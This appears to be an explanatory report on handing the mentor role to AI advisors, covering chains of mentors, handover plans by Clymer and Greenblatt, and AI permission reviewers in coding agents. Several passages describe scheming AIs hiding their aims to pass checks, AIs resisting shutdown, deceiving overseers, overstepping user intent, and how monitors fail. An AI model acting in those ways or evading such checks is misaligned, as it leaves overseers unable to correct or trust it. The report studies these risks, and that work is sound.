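# Handing the mentor role to AI advisors and chains of mentors

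## What is a mentor, and why give that role to an AI?

In AI safety research, a mentor is a trusted party to whom an AI agent hands a decision when it is unsure what to do. An agent is a system that takes actions rather than only answering questions. It handles familiar situations alone, but in unfamiliar ones it assumes the worst, holds back and asks the mentor. In most designs the mentor is a person. Some researchers would instead use another AI, which would have a somewhat weaker AI as its own mentor, and so on down to humans. This is called a chain of mentors, and the open question is whether the trust people can place in the bottom of the chain justifies any trust in the top.

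Agents need mentors because some mistakes can't be undone. A learning agent normally finds out what works by trial and error, and makes up for early mistakes later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show how this can fail with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen tells it which is which, so it needs help from someone who already knows. Their examples of mentors are a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in tricky cases, and a backup driver in a self-driving car. They prefer the word "mentor" to "supervisor" because the role is collaborative. The mentor demonstrates what to do, and the agent applies the lesson to similar situations and asks for help less often over time.

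This report uses one invented example throughout. An AI operates a city's water supply. The plant has always disinfected with chlorine, and the AI works out that chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, would last longer in the pipes. The change could also loosen lead from old plumbing, which would show up in kitchen tap water, perhaps months later, but not in the water leaving the plant. A human engineer is responsible for the system on the city's behalf. Three AI advisors stand between her and the water AI. The lower advisor is only a little more capable than she is, the middle one is more capable than the lower, and the upper one knows at least as much water chemistry as the water AI.

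### When the agent asks

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives an exact rule for when an agent should ask its mentor. The agent is an idealisation that takes far too much computation to run except in very simple settings. It considers many possible models of how the world works, called world-models, and weights each by how well it has predicted events so far. It takes the most probable models until their combined weight passes a fixed share, say 95%, and ignores the rest. Then it looks for the plan whose worst result under any of the remaining models is the least bad.

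With made-up numbers for the water supply, where 0 is the worst possible long-run score and 1 the best, the agent's beliefs might look like this:

| World-model | Weight | Score if the plant switches | Score if it keeps chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch works well | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The switch changes little | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The switch releases lead | 7% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The first two models carry only 90% of the weight, short of the 95% threshold, so the agent also considers the lead model. It leaves out stranger possibilities, which share the last 3%. Raising the threshold would include them and make the agent more timid. The worst case is 0.1 for switching and 0.6 for keeping chlorine, so left to itself the agent would keep chlorine, although it thinks the switch will probably go well.

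Before acting, the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour, each at random according to the weights, and works out how that mentor would fare in that world. Suppose it draws the optimistic model and a guess that the engineer would try chloramine in one district with new pipes and then extend it, and that this combination scores 0.85. The agent hands over the decision if 0.85 exceeds its own 0.6 by more than a random positive amount. If that amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an example Cohen and Hutter use, this combination leads to a handover one time in eight. The agent repeats the process at every step. If every plan open to it has a worst case of zero, it hands over without any comparison.

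So the agent judges itself by the worst case and its mentor by a case drawn from its actual beliefs. In familiar situations, the surviving models make similar predictions, so the two estimates are close and the agent seldom asks its mentor. In unfamiliar situations, the agent's estimate for itself falls, but its estimate for the mentor does not necessarily fall. Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability of asking falls towards zero.

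Actual agents have been much worse at this. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs for a task and measures whether the agent notices. Leading models passed 75–89% of the tasks when they had complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Most formed a wrong belief and delivered something plausible without ever asking. Rewarding a mid-sized model for well-judged questions during training made it better at both asking and completing the tasks, so the skill looks learnable.

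### Deciding and advising

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) divides asking for help into clarification, in which the agent asks a question and keeps control, and deferral, in which someone else makes the decision. Under a standard rule for deferral, the agent hands over a decision when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. An engineer's time costs much more than an AI's, so under this rule an AI mentor would receive many decisions that a human mentor never would.

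Deference means letting another party's judgement settle a decision instead of weighing it as one piece of evidence. An advisor is an AI system that supplies judgements for another agent or the principal to act on. The principal is the party whose aims the arrangement serves and who decides whether to take advice. In the water case, the engineer is the principal, representing the city.

People can use an advisor without deferring to it. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a language model that watches a conversation in which another AI tries to persuade somebody. The warden can send that person private messages, but it cannot block the persuader, and the person is free to ignore the warden. If the same model were a mentor, its word would be final, so people would be trusting it much more even though the model itself had not changed. It is also easy to start deferring to an advisor without noticing.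 An engineer who accepts every recommendation is deferring, whatever her job description.

### The vacancy

Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be "a human or some known-safe policy we would like to improve". A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so an AI that people have already found safe qualifies. Their mathematics requires only that the mentor's behaviour be among the possibilities the agent considers, so the mentor need not be wise or benevolent.

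The agent's safety depends on the mentor. A questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. Cohen denied that a mentor needs access to some ground truth about the universe, but granted that a mentor who kills everyone would make the combination of mentor and agent lethal. That seems right, and it means the system's safety depends almost entirely on the mentor being "known-safe". Cities have long experience of what engineers do when something looks odd. Somebody has to establish the equivalent for an AI mentor, and a chain of mentors is one proposal for how to do it.

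### Where human mentors run out

One reason not to simply keep the engineer is that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Reviewers develop approval fatigue and stop reading what they approve. They also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates approval fatigue with two reviewers. One gets five requests and reads each carefully. The other is just clicking "Approve" by the three-hundredth harmless request, and a malicious one gets through. The numbers are illustrative, and Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, but the mechanism is old. They trace it to Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does,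 the less practised its operator is when she has to step in.

The obvious remedy is to consult the human less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. It also cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic, which suggest that experienced users let agents proceed without review more often but also interrupt them more often. An agent that consults its mentor only when unsure already applies this remedy. Slowness alone therefore does not rule out a human mentor, at least for a decision like the disinfection switch, which can wait a week.

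Providing enough mentors is a harder problem. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that a capable mentor can be costly, that one human supervisor for every AI system may be impractical as deployments grow, and that help may arrive only after the agent has had to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when agents work together, the amount of activity to oversee compounds with the number of agents. Liaw and Plaut propose doing without a mentor. Their agent acts when its situation resembles what it knows and otherwise abstains. But they prove that if everything the agent meets is far from what it knows, no algorithm can guarantee that it will learn to do well, and the best it can do is abstain every time. Abstaining also requires a safe way to do nothing. In water treatment, for example, continuing to use chlorine is safe only until a new contaminant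 arrives that chlorine does not kill.

The most serious problem is that the engineer may be unable to judge what the agent proposes. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a common definition of scalable oversight from earlier work, as the task of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. An overseer in that position cannot redo the reasoning she is assessing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even truthful evidence can mislead her, because whoever presents it chooses the framing. For example, the water AI could show the engineer forty accurate studies of chloramine and still leave her with the wrong impression of her own pipes.

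How much this matters depends on what the mentor has to do. It is a serious problem if she watches the agent and steps in when she sees danger. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that ends in disaster, even one so intricate that she would never stumble into it herself. In their own design, the agent steps aside and she does what she would have done anyway, so she does not have to recognise the danger. But then the city gets an engineer's decision exactly when it hoped for something better. She either keeps chlorine because she cannot assess the alternative, or approves the switch without being able to assess it.

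An AI mentor could follow the water AI's chemistry well enough to judge its work, and it could be available at any hour, with a copy for every plant. But the engineer is no better placed to judge the mentor than to judge the water AI, so the original problem returns. One proposed solution is to put weaker advisors between the engineer and the mentor, so that nobody has to judge anything far above their own level.

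### Three arrangements

People who talk about chains of AI advisors may have any of three arrangements in mind, and they often slide between them.

Referral happens at the moment of decision. The water AI is unsure about chloramine and refers the question to the upper advisor. The upper advisor answers to the middle one, which checks what it can of the reasoning and can overrule it. The middle advisor answers to the lower one, and the lower one to the engineer. Most questions would be settled before they reached her, which is the purpose of the chain, since otherwise she would be as busy as before. Every advisor has to be running when a question comes up. Each link is a relation in which one party checks, advises or decides for the next, and that work is done again for every question.

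Augmentation starts from the other end. The engineer first consults the lower advisor under strict rules about what she will accept, such as accepting only claims she can check. Together they are somewhat more capable than she was alone, and they consult the middle advisor. All three then question the upper advisor about lead. Throughout, the principal keeps the right to refuse advice. Strictly speaking, this arrangement has advisors but no mentors, unless someone in the group starts accepting answers on trust.

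Succession takes place long before anyone mentions chloramine. The engineer and her colleagues test and approve the lower advisor. The lower advisor then helps to build, train or approve its successor, the middle advisor, which does the same for the upper advisor, and the upper advisor does the same for the water AI. By the time the disinfection question arises, the older systems may be switched off, and the water AI decides alone, relying on the approval passed down to it.

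Referral and succession are easy to confuse, as an early proposal shows. *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008) suggested that a chain of gradually lesser intelligences, reaching down to humans, should check a vastly superhuman AI at each step, which sounds like referral. In *AGI chaining*, a short summary of the same idea on the web forum LessWrong, humans trust the first AI, which verifies the next, and so on. This version could just as well describe succession.

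The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the middle advisor has a blind spot about old lead pipes. Under referral, the lower advisor can catch the mistake at the time if it can follow the argument. Under augmentation, the engineer can reject the middle advisor's reassurance and ask for a test in one street. Under succession, the middle advisor may have passed the blind spot years ago to an upper advisor that passed it to the water AI, and nobody is left to ask. In every version, the engineer has to judge the lower advisor without help from any other AI. That first judgement is the chain's base case, and if she gets it wrong, she has no sound basis for trusting the systems above it.

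## What chains of AI mentors have been proposed?

People have proposed chains of AI mentors for almost twenty years, at first for imagined superintelligences and more recently for the systems AI companies expect to build next. In every proposal, one system helps to judge or create another that is somewhat more capable. The proposals differ on what the less capable system has to check and on what people should do when a check fails. Most of the proposers thought much less about what to do after a failed check.

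### Checking upward from humans

Armstrong drafted *Chaining God* in 2007 and asked a mailing list for comments in March 2008. The paper considers an AI that improves itself until it is far beyond anything people can imagine. Armstrong argued that a single carefully worded wish would not make such an AI safe. He argued the same about coherent extrapolated volition, which has an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer. He wanted people to guide the AI's moral system as it developed.

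The top AI predicts what would follow from a given moral system, and people decide whether they would accept the result. Armstrong thinks this suits human abilities, because people are hopeless at predicting the consequences of some decisions but good at judging those consequences once they see them. The engineer in the water example may not know what chloramine will do to a sixty-year-old pipe, but she knows she does not want lead in people's drinking water.

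But her judgement is only as good as the forecast she gets. If the top AI leaves out the lead, she will approve the switch. So somebody has to check that the AI is trustworthy, and Armstrong gives that job to the AI itself and the chain of lesser intelligences below it. In a talk abstract, he described his approach as reducing "the hard problem of friendliness to the somewhat easier problem of trust".

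An early version of *AGI chaining* describes a chain in which each AI produces a more capable successor but stays at its own level, so that it can still talk to whoever made it. No AI may be too advanced for its maker to understand, and the first must be simple enough for people to understand. This slows development, and the chain also operates slowly if the top needs consent from the bottom before it may act.

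*AGI chaining* lists rules for what to do when a chain fails. If an AI at any level admits to being untrustworthy, or anyone else accuses it, the chain gathers diagnostic information and people start again from scratch. They also start again if the chain passes its integrity checks and then behaves badly. If it successfully resists shutdown, they can only negotiate and hope for the best. If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, the paper says "we're probably doomed". After repeated failures, or if some level reports that the chain is holding back further progress, people can either settle for what they have or accept an AI they cannot trust. This looks like the weakest rule, because an untrustworthy AI would have good reason to make that report.

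The list omits a side effect of starting again, which is that invisibly broken chains become a larger share of the chains people keep. Suppose that out of every 100 chains people build, 50 are sound, 45 break in a way somebody notices and 5 break invisibly. People discard the 45, so 5 of the remaining 55, or about 9%, are broken. If sound chains are harder to build, so that only 10 are sound, 85 break visibly and 5 break invisibly, then a third of the remaining chains are broken, even though the checks caught 85 of the 90 bad ones. These figures are invented, but something like this happens whenever people keep trying until a chain passes. The diagnostic information helps if people use it to build sounder chains, but makes the problem worse if they use it only to build chains that pass.

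Armstrong wanted his method to produce a very good future in which humanity survives. He did not expect the best possible future, because the outcome would depend on political decisions made along the way and the chain would learn only from the values people hold now. He also thought the method would still work if the top AI turned out to be less intelligent than expected, which seems right, since the chain would just be shorter.

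In a passage on institution design in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a related hierarchy of emulations, which are computer copies of human brains that people could enhance step by step. Less enhanced emulations supervise more enhanced ones and have to find out whether an enhancement has also changed a subordinate's motives. If it has, they could switch that copy off and return to an earlier one. This would lose only one step of enhancement, whereas Armstrong's proposal would lose the whole chain.

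The starting point of Bostrom's hierarchy is attractive because people have long experience of judging one another and could choose somebody with a good record as the person to emulate. But nobody can yet make an emulation of a human being, and knowing a person well is little help in predicting what she would be like after changes to her brain. A small tumour can alter someone's moral outlook while leaving the rest of their mind working normally, and a supervisor who tests mainly for ability would miss such a change.

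### Rating with the machine's help

In December 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way to get a smart overseer without building a separate one. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour. On its own it is safe but limiting, because Arthur only does things that look good to both of them, so whichever of them is the weaker judge limits what Arthur can do.

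Christiano's solution was to let Hugh consult Arthur while rating Arthur's proposals. Two rounds of this in the water case might go as follows.

In the first round, the engineer plays Hugh, and Arthur is an early, limited water AI. It suggests flushing a stagnant main, or adding slightly more chlorine in hot weather. She can rate these suggestions if she spends an afternoon on each, but she rates only a random sample, and the AI learns from those ratings to predict how she would rate the rest. After a few months, it predicts her considered judgement fairly well and has become a useful assistant.

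In the second round, a more capable Arthur suggests switching to chloramine. She could not rate that alone, so she asks a copy of the assistant she already has which streets have lead pipes and what happened to the pipes in other cities that switched. Each answer is itself an action she could rate, if necessary with help from another copy on a narrower question. She checks some answers carefully and relies on the others. Then she gives a low rating to the switch and a high rating to a trial in one street. The new Arthur learns from these ratings, which are better than any she could have given in the first round, and becomes her assistant in the third. The separate rounds are a simplification, because Christiano describes a single system that improves continuously.

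In principle this is an infinite regress, since Hugh oversees each copy of Arthur with the help of another copy. Nobody has to run the whole series, because Hugh gives a real rating only some of the time and Arthur learns to predict the other ratings.

The ratings have to express how much better one action is than another, not only which is best. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh should instead treat staying put when the bridge is safe as a very small mistake. If he rates that 0.995 and still rates driving onto a bridge that collapses 0, the expected ratings are about 0.995 for staying and 0.99 for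 driving, so Arthur stays. Similarly, an engineer who told the water AI only which option was best would teach it to ignore small chances of poisoning people.

Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh became apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would do half-hearted work, and somebody would notice. An AI with slightly wrong goals of its own would instead have a reason to hide the problem. People could also correct the design as they went along, because Arthur would accept changes to itself, and even a new overseer, if Hugh approved.

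This depends on Arthur not keeping anything important from Hugh. An AI that aims for high ratings may also find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he does not understand them. Christiano's answer was that approval should also govern Arthur's internal steps, so that it would never look for Hugh's mistakes. This would be hard for a training method to achieve. Christiano also noted that Arthur might have a motive to deceive Hugh if people accidentally specified the wrong overseer, but he expected most such mistakes to be harmless.

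In 2018, Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a training procedure called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current AI, and combines the answers. This step is the amplification, because the team is more capable than the person or any copy alone. Developers then train a new AI to give the team's answers directly. The person forms a new team with copies of the new AI, and the process repeats. Developers judge each new AI mainly by whether its answers match the team's, so if the team has a blind spot, such as never asking about old plumbing, a perfect copy of the team will have it too.

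In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in the same year, AI agents help people judge another agent's results. A reward model learns from people's judgements to score an agent's results, and developers use the scores to train the agent. When people cannot judge the results of a hard task alone, they first train helper agents in the same way. One helper might estimate corrosion in the city's pipes, and another might look for signs of lead poisoning in health records. The engineer uses their help to judge the water AI's plans, and her verdicts train its reward model. A person makes the judgement at every level, and the method works only if judging a task's results with help is easier than doing the task.

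### Handing over the research

Wyeth and Demski's proposal also keeps a principal in charge, with an advisor only slightly smarter than she is. The other recent proposals assume that people will eventually fall too far behind to judge the results, however much help they have.

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, described how this might look inside an AI company. In his example, the company's agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, as much as 5,000 people working eight-hour days. A person still clicks "approve" but would not know if the agents were making up their safety results. In Clymer's view, the company has handed over to AI once AIs do most of its AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety, whatever the official procedure.

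Clymer wants companies to do this deliberately, when they can show that it is safer than continuing human oversight. The AIs must be more capable than the people they replace in everything the job requires. They must also be more trustworthy, which for Clymer means that how they behave in tests is a good guide to how they will behave afterwards. He thinks capability is easier to show. For instance, a company could leave a year of safety research out of an AI's training data and see whether the AI rediscovers the results. Because the standard only compares AIs with human researchers, a company could meet it and still face disaster if the humans would have failed too.

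A company could hand the first AI all the remaining work of making superintelligence safe, or have it build a more capable successor and pass the work on. The company could also ask an AI whether that AI should be trusted with either job. This sounds circular, and Clymer would combine it with the other options, partly because the company would not otherwise know what the AI ought to consider before answering.

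He gave his most concrete version of the chain in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people unable to tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. The chain starts with an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months, the only version people judge for themselves. Many copies of it work together to produce what the same person might produce in six months. They use that work to create and check a six-month simulation, which creates a twelve-month one, and so on. Seven doublings give 32 years of work, and twelve give more than a thousand.

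Each step in this chain requires trust as well as control. While the three-month researchers are testing the six-month one, they can control it by limiting what it can do, so that it could not cause harm even if it tried. Once it is creating the twelve-month researcher, those limits no longer work, and they have to trust it to keep behaving as it did in the tests. Clymer accepts that control does not extend up the chain, and that the researchers at the top would be fully capable of doing something other than what people want. He expects them to be trustworthy nonetheless, because each step is small and trustworthy researchers would look for small faults in their successors and fix them.

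Other people objected that several three-month researchers may not add up to a six-month one, because some work has to happen in sequence and researchers can't fit everything they have in mind into notes for the next one. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best available and said he had chosen it because it was simple to discuss. He expects people instead to train the first trusted AIs largely on tasks with answers that a computer can check, then add some training on harder-to-judge tasks at the end. Those AIs would then find better methods for their successors. This is more realistic, but it loses much of the original argument's appeal, because going from tasks a computer can check to judging whether a successor is safe may not be a small step.

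Scheming is a worse problem. A scheming AI hides its aims to pass checks and pursues them later. A six-month researcher might do all its assigned tasks properly while planning to defect when it gets to create its successor. Clymer thinks preventing this is the main problem that people have to solve themselves. One reader asked what developers should do when they detect such a plan, since training the AI until the signs disappear may only make it better at scheming. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and checking the result with another. The reader answered that developers would mostly not know whether they had reduced the scheming or just lost the ability to detect it. Armstrong's rule of starting again from scratch would avoid training an AI to evade detection, but developers who start again many times are still selecting for chains that pass the checks.

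An AI could also fail without deceiving anyone. Another reader imagined a kind and well-behaved musician who is put in charge of the economy and makes terrible decisions. The musician was never faking, but nobody had tested him on anything like that job. Clymer replied that the AIs would follow instructions and would not need to settle new moral questions when the stakes were high. That seems too optimistic, because AIs that make almost all the decisions about their successors will meet plenty of cases that nobody wrote instructions for.

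In case the AIs are less trustworthy than they appear, Clymer adds a layer in which they watch one another. In one example, four models test each other so that a failure would raise an alarm unless all four stopped doing their jobs at about the same time. The AIs also keep testing whether these safeguards still work, and each test should show whether the next one will be reliable. If the next test won't be reliable, the work pauses until people have another strategy. Clymer describes this layer as brittle and wants it only as a second line of defence.

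Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 plan, set out in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers many of the same ideas. AIs would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with threats from elsewhere and make strategic decisions. At full deference, people could not contain AIs whose aims turned out to be bad. Greenblatt thinks rushing this would be hugely risky and would much rather have more time. His plan is mainly for a situation in which more time is not available.

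He would hand over only to AIs slightly above the minimum capability needed for the job, and probably no more capable than top human experts. Less capable AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to contain before the handover, and people can check their work more easily. Those AIs can then decide whether to build and trust something smarter, and can spend far longer on the question than people could.

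Greenblatt argues that using smarter AIs would save little time, because people will need at least a few months to make any handover safe, and this preparation will take up most of the time. Suppose it takes four months and the AIs then have two years' worth of work to do. At 20 times human speed they need five weeks, and at 500 times they need a day and a half. The second group is 25 times as fast, but the whole project finishes only about a fifth sooner. With a century of work to do, the faster AIs would save far more time, so the argument depends on how much work must be done before the AIs can safely move on to something smarter.

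The plan also requires the AIs to remain corrigible to some group of people, or to an institution that people run. Corrigible here means that an AI obeys the group, is honest with it, lets it change the AI's instructions, and does not manipulate it. The AI must also actively prevent other AIs, including any it builds, from manipulating the group. So each generation has to pass corrigibility on to the next, and sometimes work out what the requirement means in new circumstances. For example, a rule against manipulating the engineer is fairly clear for an AI that argues about as well as her colleagues do. If a later AI could persuade her of almost anything, somebody would have to decide what counts as ordinary advice. Under this plan, the AIs would mostly decide that, asking people where it helps.

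These AIs need more than obedience, because people will be asking them to work out what should be done. Greenblatt's rough target is a situation as acceptable as having a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers do the work. This has to hold for between thousands and hundreds of thousands of copies, each running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, or a decade or two of work per copy. They need good judgement about questions where nobody finds out for years whether an answer was right. AI companies have little commercial reason to train for that. Greenblatt wants developers to work on it specifically, so that AIs become good enough to take over the work before they become much more dangerous.

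Clymer expected testing for this to be expensive but not conceptually hard. Greenblatt is less confident. No test can reproduce a project of that size, and some of the most important decisions, such as whether to build a smarter AI, are too risky to test. He thinks developers could get useful evidence from tests, but that it would probably be a huge mess if they had only a few months.

Redwood Research's plan also assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming and anything else that would make the tests badly misleading. That is a very large assumption, because Greenblatt estimates that scheming would probably account for most of the risk remaining for a careful developer with months to spare. He says little about how to recover if the assumption is false, except that weaker AIs would be easier to stop, which he does not consider a promising hope.

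If the handover starts well, he thinks the chance that the AIs would manage the risks successfully is probably more than 90%, even if the developer is only about a month ahead of its competitors. The AIs would need some of that lead to keep their successors aligned as they improved them, and they could try to gain more time, for instance by arguing for new policies. People would still make the long-term decisions about values, such as how the world should be governed, and could still ignore good advice. For example, a company's leaders might reject an AI's recommendation to slow down because they would rather build superintelligence themselves, at a serious risk of disaster, than let somebody else build it safely.

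### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who checks whom | What they check | If a check fails | Where people stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 2007 | Each AI checks the next, more capable one | Trustworthiness; people also judge the moral system | Gather diagnostics and start again from scratch | At the bottom, guiding the AI's values throughout |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Less enhanced emulations supervise more enhanced ones | Whether an enhancement has changed motives | Supervisors could return to an earlier copy | The first emulations are copies of people |
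| Christiano's approval-directed agents, 2014 | A person rates an AI's actions with that AI's help | Each proposed action | The AI chooses another action, and people can correct its design | Rating a sample of actions in every round |
| Iterated amplification, 2018 | A person and copies of the current AI train the next AI | Whether its answers match the team's | More training | Leading the team in every round |
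| Recursive reward modelling, 2018 | A person judges an agent with help from other agents | The results of the agent's work | Low scores in training | Making the judgement at every level |
| Clymer, 2025 | A simulated researcher creates and tests one that works for twice as long | Whether the successor is faithful and not scheming | Disputed for scheming; an alarm from the backup layer pauses the work | Judging the first AI, then reading samples of the records |
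| Greenblatt for Redwood Research, 2026 | People test the first AIs, which build and check their successors | Judgement, alignment and corrigibility, with scheming handled separately | Delay the handover if there is time; little hope of recovery afterwards | Able to correct the AIs, and keeping long-term decisions about values |

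## Where do AI systems already stand in for the human mentor?

AI systems already do part of the mentor's job in programming. A coding agent writes and runs software on the user's computer, where it can delete files or send private data to strangers. So developers made these agents ask the user for approval before a risky step. Since spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both let users send these approval requests to another AI instead.

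### Permission from a reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. Users were mostly not reading the requests, and others had switched them off. In auto mode, a second AI model, here called the reviewer, allows or blocks each risky action in the user's place.

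Most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code can read and search files freely, and can edit files inside the project because the user can undo those edits. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, which first answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning at length, and the second answer is final. The agent gets the reason for any refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job.

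The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and found that the reviewer caught more overreach without them. In the water example, the advisor would be told what the water AI wants to do but would never see its forty accurate studies of chloramine. The drawback is that the reviewer sometimes lacks context it could have used.

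OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs permission for anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer route after four of the seven refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, the user would have had to decide on all 720. This reviewer also reads the agent's visible messages, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, so the two companies disagree about whether a mentor should see what the agent says.

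Both systems are forms of referral with two links between the action and the human, since the agent answers to the reviewer and the reviewer answers to the user. Cohen and Hutter's agent decides for itself when to ask, whereas a coding agent must ask under fixed rules about types of action. Fixed rules seem sensible because they make an agent ask even when it is confidently wrong, and agents did badly on HiL-Bench at noticing what they didn't know. The reviewer also does less than a mentor, since it can only permit or refuse an action and never takes over the task.

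Users still make some decisions themselves. In Claude Code, they can list actions that always require their approval, and those rules apply before the reviewer checks an action. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The reviewer should never approve sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure themselves.

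### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A reviewer can approve an action it should have stopped, or refuse one it should have allowed. The table below gives published rates for both. Its last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, with the figures as given in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Test | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
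|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that overstepped what the user wanted | 17% | – |
| Anthropic: 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues: requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% at most |
| Trębacz and colleagues: invented cases of overstepping | 9.7% | – |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*: 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

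OpenAI's figure for wrong refusals is an upper bound, because users approve some things they shouldn't and some of those refusals may have been right. Anthropic's 17% comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic could have had fewer misses by using only the reviewer's quick first step, which let through just 6.6% of the same actions but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second step cut those wrong refusals to 0.4% but led to more wrong approvals. OpenAI made a similar choice for a separate AI that checks every code change inside the company, accepting slightly more missed faults because people bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

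In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Suppose the engineer tells the water AI to "sort out the low chlorine readings in the east", and it proposes switching the whole plant to chloramine. A reviewer making this mistake would see that the switch is risky but treat her remark as permission for it. Knowing more chemistry would not help. More capable models may do better, since Trębacz and colleagues found that they were better at judging both risk and what the user intended.

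The independent test concentrated on such cases. It used 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as clearing out old files, in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission were not. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that it should have stopped. Some of these never went to the reviewer, but the reviewer still wrongly approved 70.3% of the dangerous actions it received. The 81% figure is far too high as an estimate for everyday work, because the test left out the easy cases. But an agent most needs a mentor when the limits are unclear, so the result counts more against AI mentors than against auto mode as a product.

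The reviewer compares much better with people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and the company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Only six of the commands that the testers stopped got past the reviewer, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to just 943. The testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

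These testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing at stake, so the study is better evidence of how people click through requests than of how well a careful engineer would judge them. Anthropic had acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who checks every action carefully. Its August figures also suggest that people still pay some attention. Users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve. A human mentor may be worth keeping to review plans, even where she has become useless for reviewing individual commands.

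Anthropic designed its reviewer mainly for agents that make honest mistakes or are too eager to help. OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that nobody should rely on it to protect against scheming. We can therefore learn little from the error rates about the danger that most worries Clymer and Greenblatt.

### Graders in training

An AI can also act as a mentor before the agent meets any user. Anthropic introduced the best-known method, constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles for how a model should behave. The model produces two answers to a question, and a language model acting as grader picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. Developers train a reward model on the grader's choices and use it to train the final model. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness, but the grader made all the comparisons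 for harmlessness.

This has become ordinary practice. In December 2024 OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in which a grader given the text of the company's safety rules scores a model's answers. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the company's current constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

Constitutional AI is the closest of the three arrangements to succession. The grader has finished its work by the time the trained model is in use, and its judgements affect the model's behaviour only through what the model learned in training. Three links connect people to the trained model: people to the grader, the grader to the reward model, and the reward model to the model in training. People choose the principles, test the finished model and decide whether to release it, but they do not make the individual judgements.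 They therefore hand over more than in recursive reward modelling, where a person remains the judge.

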